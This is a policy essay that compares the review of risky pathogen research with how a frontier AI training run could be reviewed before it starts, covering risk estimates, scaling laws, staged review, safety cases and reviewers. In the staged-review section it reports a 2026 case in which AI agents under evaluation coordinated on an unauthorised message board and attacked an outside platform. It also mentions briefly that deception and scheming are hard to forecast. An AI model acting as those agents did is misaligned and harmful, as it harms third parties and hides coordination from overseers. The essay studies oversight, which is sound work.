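Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk from flu viruses that scientists have altered to spread between mammals. US laboratories holding select agents had reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% a year per laboratory. Simple outbreak models gave a 5 to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly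 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The pandemic might then infect 24 to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. (The paper gave a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, but its inputs multiply out to about 17 million to 1.6 billion.)

Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports and concluded that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table compares the upper ends of the two estimates for a laboratory with ten staff.

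| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections before special precautions | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Under 1 in 70,000 person-years, counting only viruses | 14-fold |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Cut risk by 90% | 10-fold |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | Cut risk by 65% | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Cut risk by 80% | 5-fold |
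| Treated worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | Cuts spread by 99% | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Cuts spread by 99% | 100-fold |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Halves spread | 2-fold |

Together these come to a factor of about 40 million. Three of them are round numbers (10, 100 and 100) that multiply to 100,000. Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured the first. He based the quarantine factor on the roughly 100 people an adult meets in five days, compared with at most one in quarantine.

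In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. But they thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection. The precautions would also do nothing if the virus left the building by mistake. In three incidents at the CDC not long before, staff had sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated.

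They also objected to how Fouchier treated the absence of viral infections in the accident reports. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years the upper limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. The true limit is higher, because many of those laboratory-years had nothing to do with viruses or level 3. By the same arithmetic, an AI developer that has trained 30 frontier models without a serious accident can only rule out an accident rate above about 10% per model.

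The two sides never closed the gap. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, doubted that another calculation would help, because they disagreed even about which accidents counted as evidence. He quotes Fouchier telling a 2014 symposium, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". The Gryphon study that the government commissioned during the funding pause put more weight on relative risks. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from it a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic, a range that still spans a factor of 50.

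### Whether anyone could have foreseen the ferret result

A reviewer could have foreseen the type of danger in the ferret studies, because the scientists were trying to make H5N1 spread. It was much less clear that they would succeed. Doherty and Thomas (2012) mention in *Dangerous for ferrets* that other groups had apparently tried to engineer such a virus and failed. Many people were surprised by how few mutations it took. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* suggests that the NSABB probably had little idea what a problematic paper would look like until it saw the two ferret papers.

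The experiments didn't settle how dangerous the viruses were to people either. *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* explains that researchers rely on animals because nobody can ethically test whether a possible pandemic virus spreads between humans. None of the six ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, but Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that, with so few animals, the true death rate in ferrets could still be as high as 46%.

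Other experiments have unintentionally produced dangerous results. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) describes how scientists added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus to improve the immune response to it, but made the virus more lethal instead. The result suggested a way to defeat vaccines against human poxviruses. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, who defend much gain-of-function research, argue that only an experiment can show how virulent or transmissible an altered microbe is. This unpredictability makes such experiments scientifically valuable, but it is also a good reason to worry about approving them.

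Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, think reviewers can link most of the seven outcomes in US policy to particular genetic changes, such as adding a gene that helps a microbe evade the immune system. They agree, however, that nobody can tell from the genome of a new bat coronavirus whether it could cause a pandemic. Links between genetic changes and outcomes can also mislead. Lipsitch and Inglesby give the example of a flu mutation that scientists associated with virulence and transmission. It caused concern when it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain, but it increased neither there.

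### How scaling laws work

AI developers have an advantage over virologists, because they can train small, harmless versions of a planned model and extrapolate. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size and training data. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

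Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Both shrink as the run grows, but more and more slowly.

To fit the formula, the researchers trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, then looked for the constants that came closest to the losses they had recorded. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a small model with 10^9 parameters and 2 × 10^10 tokens, the formula gives

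1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

For the 10^26 FLOP example used earlier, with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 1.80.

The large run uses about 850,000 times as much compute. In exchange, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 8% to about 16%. (Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability, and e^−1.80 is about 0.16.)

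The forecast also depends on how the formula is fitted. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data they had reconstructed from one of the paper's graphs, and their constants give a loss of 1.88 for the same large run. That difference of 0.08 is more than twice the reduction in loss that the original formula predicts from a further tenfold increase in compute, which is about 0.03. A company can forecast more accurately by fitting the formula to its own data and to much larger trial runs.

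### From loss to test scores

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded that prediction before training finished.

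OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its coding forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. A separate test measured whether models judge a past bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had done steadily worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later tested how far such forecasts can reach. It held out the model trained with the most compute in a family, fitted a curve to models trained with less, and compared the curve's prediction with the held-out model's result. On the benchmark it studied, forecasts were useful if the largest model used in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the held-out model's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

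A regulator could require a trial run of 10^24 FLOP before approving a run of 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the trial would cost about $1.4 million, or 1% of the cost of the main run.

These studies mostly compare models that one developer trained in a consistent way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores a lot without any change in pre-training compute, so models with similar compute can score very differently. It therefore estimates how high the best post-trained models can score for a given amount of compute. A safety reviewer would find this more useful than an average, since someone will probably find the better post-training method eventually.

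### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance but large ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. If that is generally true, a reviewer who sees poor results from a trial run can't infer much about the full model.

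Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has the same probability of getting each one right. As that probability rises smoothly from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The three researchers found that most of the reported jumps occurred under scoring rules that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

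This helps forecasters, who can track success on single steps long before a model can finish the task. But the jump still matters to potential victims, because an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network may achieve nothing. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, whereas newer models often correct their own.

Some jumps do not depend on the scoring rule. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines saved checkpoints from five small public models in the Pythia family. All five abruptly learned to continue a repeated random sequence after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. An internal component known to support this skill had become active one checkpoint earlier, so anyone monitoring it would have had a warning. That is encouraging, but continuing a repeated sequence is about the simplest skill a language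 model can have, and researchers already knew which component to watch. Nobody has identified such a component for a skill like planning a cyberattack. The researchers also had to replace their definition of a jump because the original failed on an outlier late in training.

### Forecasting agents, dangerous skills and deception

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well agents would fix real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by the start of 2026. They expected 87% from the best agents and 54% from agents with a simple set-up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was only about six points too high. But it covered the whole field, which averages out the luck of individual companies,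 and a reviewer needs to know about one particular run.

Individual runs are harder to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) tested whether leading AI models could forecast how scores in a single run would develop. Across eight collections of runs, none of the models reliably beat a forecast that simply repeated the last score. On a scale where zero means equal to that method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05, with wide margins of error. Adding the full context to the curve increased GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. During flat stretches, the models also tended to predict improvement that did not come.

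Test scores are only a first step in judging whether a model has dangerous skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three kinds of evidence. Developers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model, or test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as helping a novice with laboratory work. They can also have people simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model's help. To forecast the danger before training, a developer would have to predict both the model's score and how that score translates into help for a real attacker.

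Small trial models may give no useful information about such skills. If a trial model fails all 400 tasks in a test, its true success rate is probably below 0.75%, by the same 3/*n* rule. The rate could be 0.7% or one in a billion, which would lead to very different forecasts for the full model.

Behaviour such as deception is even harder to predict, because it depends on which answers the developer rewards as well as on how able the model is. It is also difficult to predict from a finished model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the worst case for each of eleven public models across larger sets of prompts. For every model, the forecasts were too low at some of the larger set sizes. At the set size where each model's forecast was worst, the forecast probability was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier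 to predict, and the largest error came from a model with 27 billion parameters.

Forecasters can also overlook a type of danger. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 didn't cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A year later, OpenAI discussed scheming in its documents on a new model.

### What happens after pre-training

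What a developer does after pre-training makes an early forecast less reliable. As the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed, two models with about the same pre-training loss can differ greatly in ability after reinforcement learning. When a run begins, the developer may not have chosen all the tasks for reinforcement learning, and may invent a better method during the run.

The amount of computation at the time of use matters too. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition with one attempt each. When the model made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring system picked the best, it solved 93%. GPT-4o had solved 12%. An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked may not even need a scoring system. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system and can make 100 independent attempts,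 its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Tools have a similar effect, because a model that knows how to exploit a software flaw becomes far more dangerous when it can run code. These changes can happen years after training, and people other than the developer may make them. Anyone who forecasts a model's danger before training therefore has to state what post-training, tools and number of attempts they assume, and the forecast is a poor guide to the model's danger when it is used in any other way.

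### Three ways to review without a reliable forecast

A reviewer could focus on safeguards, such as the protection of model weights, instead of outcomes. Rozell goes further and argues for removing the hazard where possible. After CDC staff were exposed to possibly live anthrax in 2014, the agency noted in its review that the laboratory could have used a harmless strain, but only in the fifth of eight recommendations, after several about procedures. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model's hacking skills on a network with no outside connection, instead of relying on rules about what the model may do during the test.

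But the flu dispute was largely about safeguards. Fouchier and his critics agreed that his laboratory had airtight cabinets, but they disagreed enormously about how much the precautions as a whole reduced the risk. A reviewer of a training run must also decide how strong the safeguards need to be, which depends on how dangerous the model might become. It would make sense to require safeguards strong enough for the upper end of the forecast. This works best when the safeguards cost little compared with the run.

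The developer could also commit to a forecast range in advance and stop training if results fall outside it. The reviewer then doesn't have to trust the forecast, because a bad one will show up during training. But the more measurements the rule covers, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 90% range, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, even if the forecasts are sound. Using 99.5% ranges lowers that chance to about 10% but makes real surprises easier to miss. Developers would also be tempted to submit ranges so wide that nothing could fall outside them. And the rule only catches surprises in what is being measured, so it would not have helped with mousepox.

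The best option is probably to review in stages and use the other two methods within each stage. The reviewer would approve the run only as far as the next checkpoint, look at the results and then decide again. Each forecast would then cover a shorter distance, over which forecasts worked in the backtests. Pistillo proposes something similar, with a new safety case at each milestone and a standard list of "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark results may be uninformative before fine-tuning, so the tester would first have to briefly post-train a copy of each checkpoint.

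The stages have to begin well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's account. The agents had coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using such boards during training since May. A reviewer with access to the training logs might have caught this warning sign about two months before the attack. The case also shows that a safety test can do harm, so a reviewer should approve the test environment before the test begins.

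### A staged review, worked through

Suppose a developer plans a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the main worry is that the model could break into computer networks. The developer first trains three small models, using 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, gives each the same short post-training, and tests them on 400 break-in tasks on a sealed network. They succeed on 0.1%, 1% and 4.6% of attempts, respectively.

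OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 assumed that the negative logarithm of the success rate falls by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. Here it goes from 6.9 to 4.6 to 3.1, so it falls by a third each time. Continuing the pattern gives 2.0 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.4 at 10^26, which correspond to success rates of 13% and 26%. All the results and decisions in this table are invented:

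| Stage | Forecast | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the large run | 26% at the end, range 15–40% | Trial runs only | Approve as far as the first checkpoint, with security strong enough for a 40% model |
| Checkpoint at 10^25 FLOP | 13%, range 8–19% | 24% | Halt and make a new forecast |
| End of pre-training | 39%, range 30–48% | 37% | Allow reinforcement learning on a sealed network |
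| Before internal deployment | 50–70% with tools | 66%, or 88% with ten attempts | Let staff use it, but without access to critical company systems |
| Before release | Safeguards stop nearly all misuse | Testers get past them in some cases | Delay release until they are fixed; do not publish the weights |

At the first checkpoint, a result of 24% on 400 tasks has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the developer applies the same pattern from here, the forecast for the end of pre-training rises from 26% to 39%. The reviewer had required security for a model scoring up to 40%, and the model now has nearly an even chance of exceeding that. The run can resume after the company improves its security, or it can end with nine-tenths of the compute unused.

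The checkpoint comparison is imprecise because a large model a tenth of the way through training differs from a smaller model that has finished. The developer would need a separate forecast for unfinished models, ideally based on checkpoints from earlier runs. The reviewer would have to base the 40% limit on evidence about real attacks, because no scaling law can show what success rate is too dangerous. The reviewer would also have to accept that the model might be dangerous in some way that none of the 400 tasks measured.

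## What a reviewer would need to know about a planned training run

The reviewer in that example knew the size of the run, the trial results and the state of the company's security. In practice the developer would have to supply all of this in writing, and no AI company files such a document before training. The best guides to what it would contain are the paperwork that pathogen scientists submit, a few proposals, and the documents AI companies already write for regulators.

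### What pathogen scientists file

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who thinks a project may be borderline has to write much more than the attestation. Before submitting the proposal, the scientist and a committee at the institution do an initial risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which go to the independent review body. The scientist also names the key personnel, including foreign collaborators, who must all disclose any research support from outside the federal government.

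The mitigation plan has to keep the project out of the prohibited class. A team that wants to grow a new bat virus might therefore propose using bat cells instead of human ones, but it could not win approval by offering a better laboratory. Yet the US government's examples of safeguards include cybersecurity, locked laboratories and early disclosure to journals, none of which would stop a virus from adapting to a new host.

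An AI developer could rarely write a plan of this kind, because a frontier run is meant to increase a model's general ability. The nearest equivalent to changing the experiment is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this can reduce some risky abilities, but much of the same biology is also useful for vaccines, and a model may work out a dangerous method from harmless sources. Users can also supply the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or in a prompt. In the file for a training run, the company would therefore mostly explain how it will handle a dangerous model safely, which is the kind of plan that virologists can no longer use.

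### The equivalent file for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an application that developers would submit before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. In the proposal, a US agency modelled on the aviation regulator would authorise training based on this document alone. The application has five parts: details of the model, a training timeline, capability estimates for each checkpoint, safety measures, and the security of the data centres. The table divides these up and adds trial results, stopping conditions and internal use.

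| Entry | What a reviewer learns from it | Does it exist before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute and method | How large the run is and what is new about it | Yes |
| Data sources and exclusions | Which subjects the model will know well | Mostly; the company may generate more data later |
| Results of small runs | How quickly abilities grow with compute | Yes |
| Forecast capabilities, with ranges | How dangerous the model might become | Yes, as a prediction |
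| Post-training plan | Which skills and behaviour the company will reward | In outline |
| Test schedule | When someone will check the forecast, and on which tasks | Yes |
| Stopping conditions | Which result halts the run, and who gives the order | Yes, as a promise |
| Security of weights | Who would be able to steal the model | Yes |
| Planned internal use | What staff and AI agents could do with the model before release | As an intention |
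| Safeguards | How the company will limit misuse | As a design that nobody can yet test on this model |

In *Certified Safe*, the forecast determines how much security the developer needs during training. A developer that forecasts too high therefore spends money on unneeded security, while one that forecasts too low may have to halt training when the model exceeds the forecast. If the regulator sets security by the upper end of the forecast range, developers also have a reason not to submit absurdly wide ranges.

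Of these entries, security could have blocked the most runs. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which no AI company had reached the third level by 2024. That level should be enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A reviewer who required it then would have had to refuse every frontier run.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case explains why a run is safe, which the ten entries do not do by themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A safety case is about one system, whereas a company's safety framework is a policy for the whole organisation. The definition of a safety case used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers training as well as deployment, so a developer could write one for a training run.

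For the run in the staged review, the scope might be pre-training up to 10^26 FLOP in one named data centre. The objective would be that nobody steals the weights and the model damages no outside system. The argument could then go as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, the model will be no better at breaking into networks than the top of its forecast range.
2. The company's security can keep out anyone likely to try to steal a model that good.
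3. If a test shows a higher score, the company will halt the run before the model improves further.

For the first step, the company has only trial runs and a curve as evidence. For the second, it already has evidence, because it can hire people to attack its systems and report how far they got. For the third, it has only a promise and perhaps a record of keeping earlier ones.

Much of the evidence in a normal AI safety case comes from the finished model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts safety case evidence into seven kinds: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. Before training, a developer can compare the planned model with earlier ones, ask experts and analyse the risks, but cannot test the model, watch it in use or study its inner workings. When AISI set out its plans, it considered capability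 tests sufficient for existing models because those models were too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer planning a stronger model would have to extrapolate to argue that it will also be too weak to cause those harms.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and in such industries the document is supposed to follow a system from early development until it goes out of service. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because the planes didn't crash in tests. This supports starting the safety case before training, but the paper also objects to a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development depend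 on one another. A reviewer who has to decide before training can't wait for the complete case, so a reasonable compromise would be to start one document at the planning stage, clearly mark the missing evidence and add to the document at each checkpoint.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to rubber-stamp the project. This could easily happen with a planned run, because the argument can look complete when most of the evidence is missing.

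### What companies already write down

Some of the ten entries already reach regulators, mainly in Europe. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice developers send when they expect to cross the EU's threshold must include the estimated compute and how they calculated it. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. But it counts a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, so duties that apply throughout that life do not seem to cover the planning or the small trials.

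The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. Under the chapter, a developer writes a framework with risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and trigger points for quick tests. The trigger points can be amounts of training compute. The developer also estimates when it will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. This estimate is the closest match to the capability forecast in the table, but it applies to the company as a whole, so a developer could write "probably by mid-2027" without saying which run it had in mind.

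A second document under the code, the Model Report, covers much of the rest. It describes the training method and data, the expected uses of the model (including in building other models) and why the company considers the risks acceptable. But the report is due just before the model goes on the market, by which time the main training run is over. Companies that sign the code also promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves.

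OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the EU code and California's law. The framework describes risk tiers, tests before deployment, and protections for unreleased weights such as encryption and approval by more than one person. It doesn't mention filing a plan before training. OpenAI may assess risks during development, but the framework's risk process applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". The framework's two examples of trigger points for quick tests are the release of an updated model and a reason to think that a model's risk has changed, neither of which is a set point in a training run.

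No current rule appears to require the results of small runs, a forecast for a particular model, or a post-training plan before the developer carries it out. Developers probably have most of this information already, because they need it to plan the run, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some use risk forecasts to schedule work on safeguards. Filing it should therefore take less work than the length of the list suggests.

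Stopping conditions for a particular run would take more new work, because many company thresholds are vague. Pistillo cites the UK government's advice to use "specific, testable observations", so that everyone with the same test results would agree on whether the run has to stop.

### An invented file, and how to check it

The table fills in the file for the invented run in the staged review.

| Entry | What the company writes | Could a reviewer check it before training? |
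|---|---|---|
| Compute and method | 10^12 parameters, 1.7 × 10^13 tokens; 100,000 chips for 29 days; up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training | Yes, against chip and data-centre records |
| Data | Web text, licensed books and code; no papers on making viruses more transmissible | Partly, by searching a sample |
| Small runs | 0.1%, 1% and 4.6% of break-in tasks at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | Yes, by testing the saved models again |
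| Forecast | 26% at the end of pre-training, range 15–40% | The calculation, but not the result |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on coding and research; task list to follow | No |
| Tests | 400 break-in tasks at 10^25 FLOP, after pre-training and after post-training | The tasks, but not how well the company will run them |
| Stopping | Halt above 19% at the first checkpoint; the head of security gives the order and tells the reviewer within 24 hours | Only that the named person has the power to halt the run |
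| Weights | Encrypted; two people must approve any copy | Yes, by inspection and trial attacks |
| Internal use | 50 testers at first; other staff after a further review | No |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, a misuse filter, no public weights | The filter, on an earlier model |

The reviewer can check the compute, the small runs and the security fairly well because they already exist. Most of the weaker entries are about what the model or the company will do later.

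Compute has the advantage that there are two ways to estimate it. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, explains that developers can work from the use of their chips or from the model's design. In the invented file, the design gives the familiar 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the hardware gives

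100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 29 × 86,400 ≈ 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP.

The figures agree, so a company that wanted to hide a larger run would have to falsify two sets of records. If the chips were still training after 45 days, they would have done about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeated crashes or another innocent cause might explain the overrun, but the reviewer would know to ask why the run was taking longer.

The small runs are hard to check because the company chooses which ones to report. It might have trained 20 small models and submitted only the three with the most reassuring scores. The reviewer would need a list of every trial run and enough access to chip records to check that the list is complete.

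### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers would have good reason to worry about this file leaking, because it would contain much of the method for building a frontier model, which rivals and foreign governments would like to have. A leak could also make the public less safe, since someone else could use the method to train the same model without review.

*Certified Safe* proposes that applicants mark the entries they consider proprietary, and notes that aviation regulators hold expensive aircraft designs that are not regularly stolen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who stole an airliner's design would still need a factory and thousands of suppliers to build it. A good training trick may fit in a paragraph, and any company with enough chips could use it.

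*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the review team, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share directly. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to test their security.

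Limiting the number of readers lowers the risk of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% with 30 readers and 5% with five. But a small team has less expertise, and AI summaries might leave out a detail that a specialist would have noticed. Readers will also remember what they saw in a secure room, so Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods before auditors go to work for AI companies and before AI company employees become auditors.

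The file could be split in two. The agency would keep a short version with the compute, test schedule, forecast and stopping conditions. The training method and data would stay in a secure room at the company, where a few reviewers could check the short version against them. An embedded assessor might do some of this checking. Deciding what the public should see is a separate matter.

### When the plan changes

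A pathogen scientist must tell the funding agency if the research aims, key personnel or institutions change. The institution's committee reviews the mitigation plan at least once a year and sends any modifications to the agency for approval. If the risk of a dangerous result increases, the scientist is supposed to halt the work while the agency decides whether the plan needs adjusting.

A yearly review is much too slow for a 29-day pre-training run. Engineers may adjust the settings, replace bad data or go back to an earlier checkpoint several times in a week. The chips would spend much of their time idle if every change needed approval, but if no changes did, the company could get approval for one model and train another. Under the EU code, both sides accept that information about a company's future plans is "subject to change". That is sensible when the company is only giving notice, but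 too loose when it is asking for approval.

*Certified Safe* would require a developer to revise its later forecasts if results fell outside the forecast range. The agency's board could then require more security, and could pause the run if it would probably not have authorised training with the new forecasts. This is a good test for pausing because the reviewer applies the same standard as at the start. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

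Neither rule settles what to do about ordinary changes. For the invented run, the reviewer could agree on three classes in advance:

- **Record only:** new learning settings, a restart from a checkpoint, removal of faulty data.
- **Notify within two days:** a new data source, or up to 15% more compute.
- **Wait for approval:** a larger increase, a new kind of reinforcement learning, wider internal use, or moving the weights to another data centre.

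The reviewer should measure each change against the original file, not the latest version. Otherwise, five successive increases of 15% would double the compute (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01) without needing approval. Developers would also learn to write vague plans, because these need fewer amendments than precise ones. A reviewer could discourage this by counting only what the file describes as approved. If the file said "task list to follow", for example, the developer could not start reinforcement learning until the list arrived.

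## Who would review, and how independent they would be

A file like this is useful only if its reviewers can find the flaws in the plan and have nothing to lose by refusing it. Such reviewers are hard to find because most people who understand the work either do it themselves or know the people who do.

### Reviewers of pathogen research

The reviewers closest to a laboratory sit on its institution's committee. Under the 2026 policy, at least five members must know enough life science to review the work, and nobody may have a conflict of interest with it. The US government encourages institutions to add local residents. But the committee writes the risk-benefit assessment with the scientist, so it is partly reviewing its own work. Many of its members are also likely to work for the university that wants the grant.

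The public can at least see who sits on the separate committees that oversee laboratory safety. NIH began posting the committees' membership lists in June 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. Under a draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August, institutions would post the lists themselves.

The P3CO review group was more distant from the laboratory, but it belonged to the same department as the funder. In 2023 GAO advised HHS to publish the group's composition and expertise. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not published this information by December 2025. Staff had received threats, which gave HHS some reason for secrecy, but it could have listed the members' fields without their names.

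*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, January 2025) makes the case for an independent US authority for the life sciences. Two months later, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for a board that would review and approve federal funding for high-risk research, taking the final decision away from the funder. The 2024 text of the Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* makes the board an independent agency and has the president appoint nine members without regard to party. Such a board would be independent of NIH, but less clearly independent of the White House. The House version would let the board extend its remit to new categories of research by majority vote. Neither bill appears to have become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent review and an outright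 ban as options for Congress.

The independent review body in the 2026 policy is weaker. The funding agencies set it up, and it can only make recommendations to them. Its members will be officials and outside experts in 13 named fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The body must provide their names, presumably to the public, and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy doesn't define a conflict. To protect the body's independence, ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that a university, company or nonprofit operates under a long-term government contract. The centre would be outside NIH but would still get most of its money from federal agencies.

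The body was due in October 2026, but there is no sign that it is working yet. In early December ASPR's page didn't name the research centre or any members, and listed no reviews. ASPR promised more details "at a later date". In late November Harvard Medical School was still telling its scientists that the projects NIH had flagged were on hold.

Reviewers who are more independent of the funder don't obviously make better decisions. NIAID's specialists let the Wuhan experiments go ahead, but when NIH's specialists were overruled in 2025, tuberculosis studies they considered safe were put on the suspension list. A strict conflict-of-interest rule also excludes knowledgeable people. Only a few groups had tried to make bird flu spread between ferrets, so almost anyone who could find a subtle flaw in such a plan would be the applicant's colleague or rival. A sensible compromise would be to take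 written evidence from these specialists but let only people with nothing at stake vote. The 2026 policy would allow this, because the review body writes its own procedures.

### Reviewers of frontier AI

In AI, the reviewers with the clearest power to stop something are inside the companies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its foundation's board, can halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors. Insiders like these can ask for almost any document, but the company they oversee loses money and time if there is a delay.

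Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. But like the agencies that act under Executive Order 14409, they rely on their governments for budgets and leaders, and a government that wants its own AI industry to outcompete other countries' industries is not a neutral reviewer.

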